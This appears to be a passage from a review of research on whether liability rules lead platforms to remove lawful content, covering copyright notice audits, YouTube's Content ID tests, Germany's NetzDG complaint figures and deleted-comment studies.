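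The gain in final accuracy was highly significant when Fiala and Husovec compared the two sets of students. When they compared the students who got the dispute body with those students' own results from the first half of the game, the gain was smaller, from 70% correct to 75%, and not significant. Fiala and Husovec attribute this to mistakes becoming more common with experience. Harder mazes in the second half would have the same effect. The comparison between the two sets of students is more reliable because it uses only the second half for both.

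The dispute body lowered providers' average earnings from 9.44 to 8.22 tokens a round and raised creators' from 7.24 to 8.19. Their combined earnings hardly changed, but that total leaves out anyone else who would have gained or suffered from the posts.

### How far the game resembles a platform

The experiment is good evidence that people remove fewer lawful posts when wrongful removal costs them something. It doesn't test whether a penalty for keeping unlawful posts causes over-removal, because every provider in the game faced that penalty. A third version without the penalty would have shown how many lawful posts students remove anyway.

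Fiala and Husovec also assumed that the dispute body never makes a mistake. If it had decided one complaint in ten wrongly, it would have got 9 of the 90 wrong, and final accuracy would have fallen by only about two points. The larger risk is that creators would stop paying 5 tokens to use a body they didn't trust. The Digital Services Act has since provided for real dispute bodies, which have to decide cases without a known correct answer like the one each maze had.

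Half of the posts in the game were lawful, so its error rates are hard to apply elsewhere. A provider that removed every post would be wrong half of the time. If 90% of the posts reported to a real platform were unlawful, the same policy would be wrong only 10% of the time. If most of the reported posts were lawful, it would be wrong more than half of the time.

Providers in the game also earned nothing from the posts they kept. A real platform has advertising income and users to lose, so B starts above zero and the pressure to remove is weaker. Fiala and Husovec cite Google as an example. It contests many requests to delist search results under the EU's "right to be forgotten", presumably because people value a search engine for being complete. They think Google takes less care over copyright complaints.

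The game also had no classifier. Each student looked at one maze at a time and could not buy more time, hire help or build a better tool. The game therefore can't show whether a platform would respond to a new fee by moving its threshold or by spending money on accuracy.

The result depends mainly on users complaining. Fiala and Husovec cite evidence that real users often contest fewer than 1% of removals. Some of those removals are correct, so users could be contesting a larger share of the wrongful ones. But if only 1% of wrongful removals led to a successful complaint, a payment of 8 tokens would add just 0.08 tokens to their average cost. With L still at 5, the removal threshold would be below 2%, almost as low as with no dispute body.

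## Audits of copyright notices and automated copyright filters

Copyright owners have sent American internet companies huge numbers of real notices under section 512, the safe harbor for companies that remove material when notified. Audits of these notices use far larger samples than the false-notice experiments, but the auditors have to judge whether each notice is valid.

Most of these audits draw on Lumen, a public archive formerly called Chilling Effects. A few companies voluntarily send it copies of the notices they receive. Google supplied 99.4% of the notices in the largest hand-checked audit, but it does not share notices about YouTube, so the audits describe search engines better than social networks. When Google grants a request about a search result, it removes the link, but the page stays online.

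### What providers do when they are unsure

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices. Most providers said they remove material even when unsure that the complaint is valid. Four reported a takedown rate of 100%.

Providers often gave the risk of liability as their reason for acting on notices. One provider, which has a board to review borderline cases, described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Staff at another try up to six times to find the material a notice describes because they fear statutory damages, yet 7% to 8% of the requests it receives concern material that isn't on its servers.

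Some providers resisted more. Most of these received few enough notices for people to review them, and at one large company as many as fifteen people might look at a difficult request. Sites with loyal communities of users were the most willing to dispute notices. If a post looks like fair use, one provider asks the sender to withdraw the notice, which sometimes works, and removes the post if the sender refuses.

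A site like this loses something when it deletes a lawful post (B in the earlier formula), because users who feel badly treated may leave. That loss is large enough for the site to check a notice and argue about it, but not to risk a lawsuit (L).

The interviews are direct evidence that fear of liability causes removals, since the people who decide on removals give it as their reason. But providers would benefit from lower damages, so they also have a motive to blame the law. Google helped fund the research, although Urban and colleagues say it didn't direct their approach or see the results before publication.

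### From 876 notices to 108 million requests

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter carried out the first large audit, *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006). They read all 876 notices the archive received between January 2002 and August 2005, and found that 31% raised a serious question about the copyright claim itself, such as whether the use was fair or whether copyright protected the material at all.

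Law professor Eric Goldman reviewed an early version of Urban and Quilter's results in *DMCA Online Safe Harbor Empirical Study by Urban and Quilter* (2005). He reported that the senders of 57% of the notices to Google were trying to get competitors out of its search results. He also pointed out that the study couldn't show how much damage the bad notices did, because nobody knew how the companies had responded.

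By 2013, large copyright owners were using software to find links and send notices about them. Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of just over 1,800 from the 108 million requests that the archive received in six months of that year. Each request is for a company to remove one item, usually a link, and a single notice can contain thousands of requests. A team that included law students at Berkeley checked the sample by hand. All the requests in it appeared to come from automated systems, and more than two thirds concerned torrent or file-search sites.

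The team found that 28.4% of the requests raised a substantive question. About 15% didn't clearly identify the copyrighted work or the material to remove. One in 14 raised a question of fair use. About one in 25 linked to something other than the work claimed. For instance, the British music industry's trade body asked Google to remove a song by the singer Usher, but the link led to a film called *House of Usher*.

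Urban and colleagues drew a separate sample of just over 1,700 requests to Google's image search. Individuals and small businesses sent most of these, often about pictures on blogs, personal websites and social media. In this sample, 70.2% of requests raised substantive questions.

About 70% of the image requests were questionable, but one person had sent about 53% of all image requests. That person's requests were probably all invalid because they concerned something other than copyright. Among requests from everyone else, 36.8% were questionable, which accounts for the other 17 or so percentage points. The 36.8% rate is the better guide to ordinary senders, since a single determined person can greatly raise the overall rate in a complaints system.

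### Missing information

Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, used software to look for missing information in about 3.3 million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. On average, 5.5% of each year's notices contained at least one complaint that didn't describe the copyrighted work, and 9.8% contained at least one that gave no link to remove.

Complaints with no link waste time, but they give Google nothing to remove. Some may result from senders' efforts to avoid mistaken claims. In one lawsuit, a declaration for the film studio Warner Bros. described a system designed to leave out files that it might have misidentified. Seng suggests that senders who delete doubtful links in this way may forget to delete the empty complaint.

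In 2015, senders that appeared to belong to Google's program for trusted copyright owners produced 98% of the empty complaints, so inexperience doesn't explain most of them. By contrast, the share of notices with missing descriptions fell from 5.8% in 2014 to 0.05% in 2015. Seng thinks Google may have tightened the rules for its forms, in which case a simple software check removed a common error without any change in the law.

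### When a questionable request leads to a wrongful removal

Goldman's objection also applies to the later samples, because a questionable request doesn't always cause a wrongful removal. A court might decide that a possible fair use was not fair. A request that describes a song badly may still link to a pirated copy of it. Even a request whose target doesn't match the work it names can lead to the removal of unlawful material, since a pirate site without the Usher song may have an unlicensed copy of the film. Some requests in the sample also concerned sites that had already closed.

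Seng adds that 28.4% is an upper limit, because the team checked the links months after the requests. Many pirated files would have been gone by then, so the pages still online were more likely to be lawful than the ones that had disappeared.

This would be a serious flaw if Urban and colleagues had counted only the requests they could check fully, but they also counted the 26% whose material they couldn't examine, and treated those as valid unless they had evidence to the contrary. If all the questionable requests were among the other 74%, the rate in that group was about 38%. Seng's argument is a good reason to distrust the 38%, but it doesn't make 28.4% an upper limit.

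Urban and colleagues think their figure is too low, because they gave senders the benefit of the doubt and Google had not sent the archive some of the notices it refused. The figure seems a reasonable estimate of how many requests deserved closer review, but it can't be used as a rate of wrongful removal.

Google probably granted most of the questionable requests. According to Google figures that Seng cites, it removed 97.5% of the links reported in 2011 and 2012, and more than 98% in 2015. If it refused 2.5% of requests in 2013, and all the refused requests were questionable, it would still have granted about nine in ten of the questionable requests.

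Twitter complied with 61.8% of copyright requests in the second half of 2013 and 74.0% in the second half of 2015, while Microsoft's search engine Bing complied with 99.77% in late 2018. Twitter may have received worse notices. It may also have had more to lose by removing material, because a post matters more to a social network than a link does to a search engine. Either way, section 512 doesn't compel companies to grant nearly every request.

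The audits of notices mainly measure senders' mistakes. Platforms also make mistakes when they act on a faulty notice or remove too much in response to a valid one. Most providers told Urban and colleagues that they would remove material to avoid liability, even if that meant also removing lawful content on the same page.

Some platforms let senders of copyright notices remove material directly, so nobody at the platform can catch a mistake first. The file-storage site Hotfile gave Warner a tool for doing this. In a later lawsuit, Hotfile complained that Warner had targeted 271 files belonging to the games company Electronic Arts and had made eight requests about a free program in which it had no rights. The court found enough evidence to suggest that Warner had knowingly targeted files it had no right to remove.

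Liability gives platforms a reason to accept bad notices. It doesn't directly cause anyone to send them, but a sender who expects every notice to succeed has less reason to check it first.

### Why uploaders rarely send counter-notices

Under Section 512, an uploader can contest a removal by sending a counter-notice. The host passes it to the original complainant, who has about two weeks to sue. If the complainant doesn't sue, the host can restore the post without losing the safe harbor.

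Only one of the companies and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Some services that handled thousands of notices received none. One copyright owner sent Google almost 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices, or fewer than one per thousand.

One possible explanation for the small number of counter-notices is that most notices are correct. One copyright owner said that two of the seven counter-notices it received resulted from its own administrative errors, and that the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew it wouldn't sue them there. Other copyright owners also described receiving counter-notices from obvious pirates.

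Providers gave a different explanation, saying that most users know little about copyright and that the notices frighten them. Someone who sends a counter-notice risks a lawsuit and has to give the complainant their name and address. One provider described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints to find out where their former wives lived. Even when a counter-notice succeeds, the post usually stays offline for at least ten days, which can be too long for news or an election campaign.

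One provider's experience suggests some users accept removals they could have contested. The provider closes accounts after three notices, and its users tended to ignore the first two and contest the third. The third notice is no more likely to be wrong than the first, but a user who accepts it loses the account. This is only one company's impression, though.

The samples of requests to Google's search services contained no sign of counter-notices. This is weak evidence that the requests were valid, because section 512 doesn't require search engines to tell website owners about a removal or to offer them a counter-notice process.

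Counter-notices are no longer rare on some platforms. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners obtained through YouTube's public web form that year, or just over 267,000. YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6% of the requests made through the form were probably false claims of ownership.

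### How Content ID differs from a legal notice

YouTube receives far more claims through Content ID, its automatic matching system, than through copyright notices. It launched the system in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Approved rightsholders supply reference recordings and choose in advance what YouTube should do when an upload matches one. They can block the video, take its advertising income or track its audience, with different settings for each country.

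YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before. These claims, which are not legal notices, made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site.

| YouTube in 2025 | Web form for legal requests | Content ID |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any copyright owner | 7,626 approved rightsholders |
| How many used it | 295,531 | 4,454 |
| Usual result | YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a strike | The video stays up and the claimant takes advertising income |
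| Share that uploaders contested | 9.9% | 0.51% |

YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID partly because badly managed reference files could affect lawful expression. As a result, a few thousand companies make almost all of the copyright claims on the site.

When an uploader disputes a copyright claim on YouTube, the company that made the claim reviews the dispute first and has 30 days to respond. If it rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the company has seven days to drop the claim or send a formal removal request. A formal request can lead to a strike against the channel, and YouTube can close a channel after three strikes. The uploader can respond to the request with a counter-notice, and YouTube restores the video if the company doesn't sue. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the counter-notice stage, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit.

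### Why the dispute rate is not an error rate

Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million Content ID claims in 2025 and won 67% of the disputes, defeating about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. If they had disputed every mistaken claim, and every victory had corrected a mistake, the error rate would be 0.35%. But if they disputed only one mistaken claim in twenty, it would be about 7%.

Nobody knows what share of mistaken claims uploaders dispute. EFF points out that users have little time or money to press YouTube for improvements and no real alternative to the site. Many uploaders also have little reason to dispute a claim. If a video of a family party would earn nothing, its owner loses no money when a record company takes the advertising income, and disputing the claim could eventually bring a copyright strike.

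Uploaders contest legal requests about twenty times as often as Content ID claims, perhaps partly because legal requests remove the video and threaten the channel, which gives people more reason to fight them. YouTube also found attempted abuse on its web form for removal requests, which is open to everyone, at more than ten times the rate across its other copyright removal tools. The dispute rate therefore depends on the stakes as well as the number of mistakes.

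The 67% success rate also has problems, because the claimant decides the first round. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days, but counts as resolved in the claimant's favor if the claimant upholds it. An uploader can therefore win against a valid claim because the claimant missed the deadline, or lose to an invalid one because the claimant upheld it. In a study of 29 successful disputes, claimants had released eight claims and let the other 21 expire.

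In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, or rightsholders may make manual claims mainly in harder cases, such as very short clips, which uploaders have more reason to contest.

### Testing Content ID with known answers

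The Israeli experiment with planted clips covered only a few sites in 2013. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), still a preliminary draft, reports a similar but much larger test of Content ID.

Earlier research on YouTube mostly observed which videos disappeared. In *Playing with machines*, for example, Gray and Suzor (2020) applied machine learning to 76.7 million videos. Arnórsson and colleagues note that such work covers only removals, while most videos that Content ID matches stay online.

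Researchers uploaded 15,740 videos to YouTube, each with a blank screen and a soundtrack, and kept them private so that the public couldn't watch or report them. One group of 790 videos contained old classical music that was out of copyright, in performances released under open licenses. YouTube's rules bar anyone from claiming such recordings through Content ID, but matches with rightsholders' reference files still produced claims on 359 of the 790 videos (45.4%).

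A second group contained 4,000 commercial recordings that were under copyright. Content ID missed 1,814 of them, which by coincidence is also 45.4%.

When the software flagged a commercial recording, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. In claims on the classical music, it identified the right composition 92.6% of the time but always matched the music to the wrong recording. For instance, it might mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for someone else's 2010 recording.

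Many of the other errors came from information that rightsholders supply. YouTube doesn't ask them when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the music has become free to use. One claimant accounted for 81 of the 417 claims on the classical music. Arnórsson and colleagues say that this claimant regularly claims works it doesn't own, using false information about who composed them. The system listed one piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, as the work of Bartók, who died in 1945.

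Content ID also handled national differences in copyright badly. Arnórsson and colleagues tested early twentieth-century compositions that were still under copyright in the EU, some of which were free to use in the United States. Of the claims on works that were free in the United States, 49% applied there anyway, compared with 62% of claims on works still under US copyright. Among works by the same composer, the gap was only 6 to 10 percentage points. Rightsholders seem to choose the countries where claims apply for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each piece.

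The 45% figure from the classical music test is the share of one kind of free music that received a Content ID claim. The share of all claims that are wrong could be far lower. Classical music is a hard case because many nearly identical recordings exist. The test also left out fair use. Still, it shows that errors can be very frequent on some lawful material even when the dispute rate is only 0.51%.

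Nobody appears to have published a hand-checked audit of legal notices since 2020 on the scale of the 2013 samples. Seng's paper came out in 2021, but its data end in 2015, when the archive received about 565 million requests. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search alone processed more than five billion requests in 2025, many of them for pages Google had never indexed.

Content ID missed protected music as often as it flagged free music, so its errors don't look like the result of a low removal threshold. The system flagged about 90% of recordings from the three major record companies and roughly half of those from other labels. YouTube may be protecting itself best against the companies most able to sue it, or the major labels may have better access to the system and submit more of their music.

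Liability may also have encouraged YouTube to design Content ID so that it can pay rightsholders from a video's advertising income instead of removing the video. Rightsholders chose this option for more than 90% of claims in 2025. It lets YouTube keep the video while avoiding most of the legal risk. If the claim is wrong, the uploader usually loses advertising income rather than viewers.

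## Complaint counts and reviews of deleted comments under Germany's NetzDG

When Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017, critics predicted that its fines of up to €50 million would lead platforms to delete lawful posts in bulk. In the first half of 2018, YouTube rejected 73% of complaints and Twitter rejected 89%. These rates are evidence against the crudest version of the prediction, that platforms would delete most of what people complained about, but they don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. A later study of deleted comments found that nearly all of them were lawful, but could not establish who had deleted them.

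Critics had an example on 1 January 2018, the first day the law fully applied. Twitter and Facebook took down a post in which the far-right politician Beatrix von Storch accused the Cologne police of appeasing "barbaric, gang-raping Muslim hordes of men". Twitter then suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking her. Echikson and Knodt (2018) report in *Germany's NetzDG*, written for the Brussels think tank CEPS, that Twitter blocked von Storch's post under German law but suspended the magazine under Twitter's own rules.

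### The first complaint figures

NetzDG required networks that received more than 100 complaints a year to publish figures every six months. Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018), in *NetzDG-Berichte*, compiled the first round, for January to June 2018. (They print YouTube's total as 241,827, but a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, gives 214,827, which fits the removal rate.)

| Platform | Items reported | Removed or blocked | Removal rate | Staff on NetzDG complaints |
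|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% | 65 |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% | About 100 |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% | Just over 50 |

YouTube and Twitter made more than 90% of their removals within 24 hours. Each Twitter reviewer had nearly 900 items a month to deal with. Each Facebook reviewer had fewer than five, and the company consulted outside lawyers 54 times. Twitter still removed the smallest share of reported items. This is weak evidence against the idea that rushed reviewers delete whatever they are unsure about, because Twitter may also have received more baseless complaints.

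Removal rates under NetzDG were far below those for copyright, where Google removed more than 97% of the links reported to it. This is probably partly because a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can owe damages for that work, whereas NetzDG fined platforms only for systematic failures, not for single wrong decisions. Also, most copyright notices come from companies that send them as a business, while any user could file a NetzDG complaint about a tweet.

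### Facebook's complaint form and the fines

YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to their existing menus for reporting posts. Facebook put its form on a separate page, reached through a link beside the company's legal details. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, adds that the form warned users that false statements could be punishable, although the rule on false statements doesn't cover those made to private companies. She thinks Facebook very probably broke NetzDG's requirement that the reporting procedure be easy to recognize.

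Facebook (2018) counted 886 complaints in the first half of the year, about the 1,704 items in the table. In the second half it received 500 complaints about 1,048 items and deleted or blocked 369 posts, according to IRIS, a European newsletter on media law. YouTube and Twitter each received more than 250,000 complaints in the same six months.

In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced NetzDG, fined Facebook €2 million. Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, says the fine was for a faulty transparency report for the first half of 2018. Holznagel, in *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home*, says it was for making the complaint form too hard to find. He cites a news report that Facebook paid a total of €5 million in fines under NetzDG.

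*Probleme und Potenziale des NetzDG* (Schulz, Kettemann and Heldt 2019) reports that by April 2018 the Office had received about 400 submissions from people who said that platforms had not responded properly to their complaints. As of 2023, however, the Office had not fined any platform for systematically failing to remove illegal posts, though a case of that kind was pending against Twitter. A separate case was pending against the messaging service Telegram. A platform that used the Office's record to estimate its expected penalty would have concluded that its complaint form and its statistics were the main risks.

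The fines may still have led to more deletions by making it easier to complain. Holznagel says platforms made adjustments after the proceedings against Meta, Facebook's parent company. In the first half of 2023, Facebook received 124,597 NetzDG complaints, about 140 times as many as in the first half of 2018. It removed or blocked the content in 13.1% of cases, a lower rate than in 2018 but still about 16,300 complaints. Other things also changed in those five years, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the complaint form.

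### House rules before German law

Heldt found that all three platforms first checked a reported post against their house rules and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. If it didn't, and the user had complained under NetzDG, reviewers checked it against German criminal law and blocked it only in Germany if it broke that law.

This order suits a global company, because one set of rules is cheaper to apply than many countries' criminal codes. It also means that platforms removed many posts after NetzDG complaints without deciding whether they were illegal. Google, for instance, made most of its removals under YouTube's own guidelines. Echikson and Knodt describe Twitter as an exception that judged German complaints by NetzDG's narrower standard, which might help explain its low removal rate.

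NetzDG complaints were also a tiny part of moderation in Germany. Facebook had earlier said it made more than 100,000 decisions a month about content on its German version. At that pace, the 1,704 items reported under NetzDG in the first half of 2018 were about 0.3% of its decisions. In the same six months, Facebook blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred and removed about six million worldwide under its own rules on hate speech.

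If the threat of fines led a platform to broaden its house rules or enforce them more strictly, most of the extra deletions would be missing from the complaint figures. Heldt considers this possible but uncertain. Some platforms had little room to broaden their rules. The petition site Change.org, which also had to report under NetzDG, already forbade users to break national law.

### What the evaluations concluded

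A platform with a low removal rate may still be removing too much, or too little. YouTube removed 58,297 of 214,827 reported items. If 10% of the reported items were illegal and YouTube removed all of those, about 63% of what it removed was lawful. If a third were illegal, YouTube left up at least 13,000 illegal items, even if it never removed a lawful one. Somebody would have to review the items to tell these cases apart.

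Defenders and critics of the law both claimed support from the first reports. Gollatz and colleagues report that a senior justice ministry official expressed satisfaction with the law, and the governing conservatives saw no sign of over-removal. A Google spokesperson said the deadlines justified the worry about over-removal. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, wanted an independent authority to look for wrongful removals.

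Echikson and Knodt also interviewed regulators, companies and campaigners. They concluded that the law had not forced platforms to "take down, ask later", but doubted that it had done much against hate speech. They also pointed out that deleting lawful posts carried legal risk. In August 2018 an appeals court in Munich held that Facebook could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, although one in Dresden had ruled earlier that month that it could delete lawful hate speech under its own rules.

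Heldt agrees that the feared over-removal doesn't seem to have happened. But she thinks the reports are too uninformative to guide revisions to NetzDG or the writing of similar laws, mainly because Facebook's figures aren't comparable with the others.

The German government commissioned an evaluation from the law professor Martin Eifert and reported to parliament in 2020. Holznagel cites the government's report to support his view that platforms could cope with the deadlines, since they made most decisions within 24 hours. He goes further than Heldt and says the NetzDG statistics have proved the fear of over-removal unfounded. Holznagel is a judge who helped draft the law while working at the justice ministry, so he knows it well but is hardly neutral. His evidence is also the low removal rate, which he puts at about 10% to 20% on average, but a removal rate can't show whether the removals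 were correct.

The legal scholar Marc Liesching and eight co-authors carried out a separate study, *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, without any public or private commission. They reviewed earlier studies and the platforms' reports, worked out possible criteria for "overblocking" and applied them. If the term covers every removal of a lawful post, platforms were overblocking long before 2018, because their house rules forbid much that the law allows. If it covers only lawful posts that a platform would have left up without NetzDG, removal figures from Germany alone aren't enough to count them.

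### Illegal material that stayed up

Critics originally complained that the platforms removed too little. In tests in 2016 and 2017, the youth-protection organization Jugendschutz.net reported to each platform 200 items that it considered illegal. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The justice minister used these results to argue for NetzDG, though opponents questioned how sound they were.

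The Counter Extremism Project, a policy group that favors automatic filtering of extremist material, had supported the CEPS study and ran its own test two years after the law took full effect. *NetzDG 2.0* (2020) describes how the group's staff searched YouTube, Facebook and Instagram by hand for the logos of organizations banned in Germany, such as Islamic State and the neo-Nazi group Combat 18. They left out news reports and commentary, where showing such a logo can be lawful. Between 31 January and 14 February 2020 they reported 92 items through the NetzDG forms, each time citing the relevant ban and linking to the official announcement.

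| Platform | Items reported | Blocked or removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Facebook | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Instagram | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All three | 92 | 40 | 43.5% |

These were among the easier legal questions about online speech, and a cautious platform would have removed nearly everything on the list within the law's 24-hour deadline. YouTube blocked some videos and left up others that were almost identical, with the same logo and sometimes the same people. Its reviewers or software seem to have applied the rule inconsistently, and moving a removal threshold would not fix that. By 22 April, YouTube had told the group that it had blocked all the reported videos.

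The sample was small and hand-picked, and the YouTube part drew heavily on material from one banned Islamist group. It also contained no lawful material, so it could not have detected over-removal. A platform can leave up a banned group's videos while deleting harmless comments elsewhere. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of NetzDG made YouTube delete whatever people reported.

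The group also found almost 3,000 more videos by the same Islamist organization, with over 18 million views in total, but didn't have the capacity to report them. NetzDG's removal duties applied only after a complaint. Griffin argues in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* that much hate speech is never reported because the people who see it agree with it. The civil-society groups she interviewed, which represent the people such posts target, thought the law had made little difference to the amount of hate speech online.

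### Deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden

The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) takes a more direct approach by examining the deleted comments themselves. The think tank picked ten large Facebook pages and ten large YouTube channels in each of three countries, half from media outlets and half from politicians or parties. For two weeks in each country, in June and July 2023, its software collected the comments on recent posts every ten minutes on Facebook and every eight on YouTube. The think tank counted a comment as deleted if it appeared in one collection and was missing from a later one.

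The software collected 1,276,731 comments, of which 43,497 disappeared. Specialists in each country's law then judged the legality of random samples of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in Germany and France, and of all deleted comments in Sweden, where there were only about 800 per platform. They did not code breaches of marketing law as illegal. They could see the post or video under discussion, but not the comment that a reply was answering, which sometimes made the reply's legality hard to judge.

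| Country and platform | Comments collected | Deleted | Share deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 353,378 | 2,065 | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 201,349 | 23,070 | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 353,366 | 4,201 | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 173,516 | 12,537 | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 175,217 | 813 | 0.46% | 94.6% |
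| Sweden, YouTube | 19,905 | 811 | 4.07% | 94.6% |

Native speakers sorted the lawful comments by content. In Germany, more than 80% of the deleted comments on each platform were what the study calls general expressions of opinion, with no insults, hate speech or advertising. One denied that there was a climate crisis. Outside Germany, more of the deleted comments were of little value. On the Swedish Facebook pages, for example, 29.5% were spam.

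Mchangama (2024), in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, sees the German results as a sign that platforms are excessively cautious, possibly because of the fines. He directs the think tank that did the study. The study itself says it cannot statistically link NetzDG to the high deletion rate on German YouTube.

The great majority of deleted comments were also lawful in France and Sweden, which had no NetzDG. An earlier study with similar methods in Denmark, which also lacked the law, found that 6.2% of comments on five media outlets' Facebook pages disappeared. Only 1.1% of those were illegal, the same share as among deleted comments on German YouTube. Most comments are lawful to begin with, so almost any kind of deletion that isn't aimed specifically at crimes will remove mostly lawful ones.

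The results also differ by platform, although NetzDG applied to both. The German YouTube channels lost a larger share of their comments than the French ones, but the German Facebook pages lost only about half as large a share as the French pages.

If NetzDG had lowered removal thresholds, platforms in Germany should also have caught more of the illegal comments. Scaling up the samples suggests that about six illegal comments disappeared from the German Facebook pages and about 330 from the French ones, although almost the same number of comments was collected in each country. Germans may have posted fewer illegal comments during those weeks. In France, police killed 17-year-old Nahel Merzouk during the collection period, and riots followed. French law on insult and defamation may also cover more of what angry people write.

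The study also does not show whether the commenters, the page administrators or the platforms deleted the comments. The think tank points out that Meta finds about nine in ten of the items it acts on before any user reports them, but that figure covers only Meta's own actions, not deletions by commenters or administrators. Fifteen of the 60 pages and channels published rules for comments, and ten required comments to be relevant to the post. An administrator who enforces a relevance rule will delete lawful comments under any liability regime.

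When a platform deletes a comment, it will often be enforcing its house rules. Google removed more than 853 million YouTube comments worldwide in the first quarter of 2023, and software first flagged 99.4% of them. Such global filtering could explain why YouTube had much higher deletion rates than Facebook in all three countries. The German channels included Deutsche Welle, a state-owned broadcaster that often publishes in English for an international audience, so some of the deleted "German" comments probably came from people in other countries.

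NetzDG complaints can't directly account for many of these deletions. In the first half of 2023, YouTube received 193,131 complaints under the law and removed or blocked the content in about 30,900 cases (15.98%). The ten German channels in the study lost 23,070 comments in two weeks. The law could still have affected those comments indirectly, through stricter house rules or more sensitive filters, but the study can't separate that effect from other causes.

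The Future of Free Speech suggests that removing too much lawful material may be a worse problem than leaving up too much illegal material. Its data can't support that comparison, because nobody checked the legality of the 1.2 million comments that stayed up. The study also misses anything that software blocked before the collector's next visit, which could include many of the fastest automated removals. It does establish that a lot of ordinary political opinion disappears from large pages, usually with no way for the public to find out why.

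### After NetzDG

The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023 and took full effect on 17 February 2024, displacing most of NetzDG. It gives users a right to complain when a platform removes their posts. Germany had tried to add such a right to NetzDG in 2021, but the major platforms successfully challenged it in court.

Later data have not settled whether NetzDG caused over-removal. Truong and colleagues found that nearly all entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions cite platforms' terms of service. These entries don't show whether a post was lawful, or whether fear of a fine influenced the rule it broke. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, argues that both laws encourage platforms to remove lawful speech, citing tight deadlines, unclear legal definitions and reliance on AI. These are reasons to expect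 over-removal, but they don't show how much occurred.

The change of law makes a better test possible. The Future of Free Speech suggested repeating its count once the Digital Services Act applied everywhere. If deletions had risen in France and Sweden, which never had NetzDG, but not in Germany, the law would be a more likely cause than national moderation habits. The test would work only if researchers could find out which comments the platforms themselves had deleted.

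## Before-and-after studies of changes in liability

Researchers can estimate the effect of a new liability law by comparing how removals change in a country that adopts it and in a similar country that does not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose platforms in the country with the new law wrongly remove 2% of lawful posts before it and 5% afterwards, while the rate in the comparison country rises from 2% to 3%. If the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the law caused two of the three extra percentage points. The estimate will be wrong if the rates were already changing differently, or if something else, such as an election, affected only one country at about the same time. The method can also understate or miss a real effect if a platform responds to a German law, for example, by tightening its rules worldwide, because it will then remove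 more posts in the comparison country too.

Researchers have compared hateful language, violence and missing videos before and after changes in the law, but not rates of wrongful removal.

### Hateful tweets in Germany and Austria

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) studied the effect of NetzDG on Twitter. Andres and Slivko compared followers of the far-right AfD party who lived in Germany with followers of its Austrian counterpart, the FPÖ, who lived outside Germany. Their data cover about 160,000 German-language tweets about migration or religion from the 18 months before and the 18 months after the law fully applied in January 2018. Google's Perspective software scored each tweet from 0 to 100 on six measures, including "identity attack", meaning hostility toward people because of the group they belong to.

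Identity-attack scores fell by 2.6 points in Germany relative to the comparison group, on a scale where the average tweet scored 57. Scores for toxicity and insults fell by about 2 points, and scores for threats did not change measurably. The number of tweets with an identity-attack score above 80 fell by 11%, or about one fewer per user every three months. A change that small may explain why the campaign groups Griffin interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* noticed little difference.

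These estimates adjust for differences between users. The unadjusted averages show how much depends on the comparison group:

| Average score | Germany, before | Germany, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 59.9 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Toxicity | 45.4 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| Severe toxicity | 33.4 | 28.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 |

For identity attacks, the rise in the comparison group is more than twice as large as the fall in Germany. The FPÖ joined Austria's government in December 2017, two weeks before NetzDG fully applied, and this may have changed what its followers wrote. Andres and Slivko control for election days but not for the change of government. The result for severe toxicity is more convincing, because the German average fell while the comparison group's average hardly moved.

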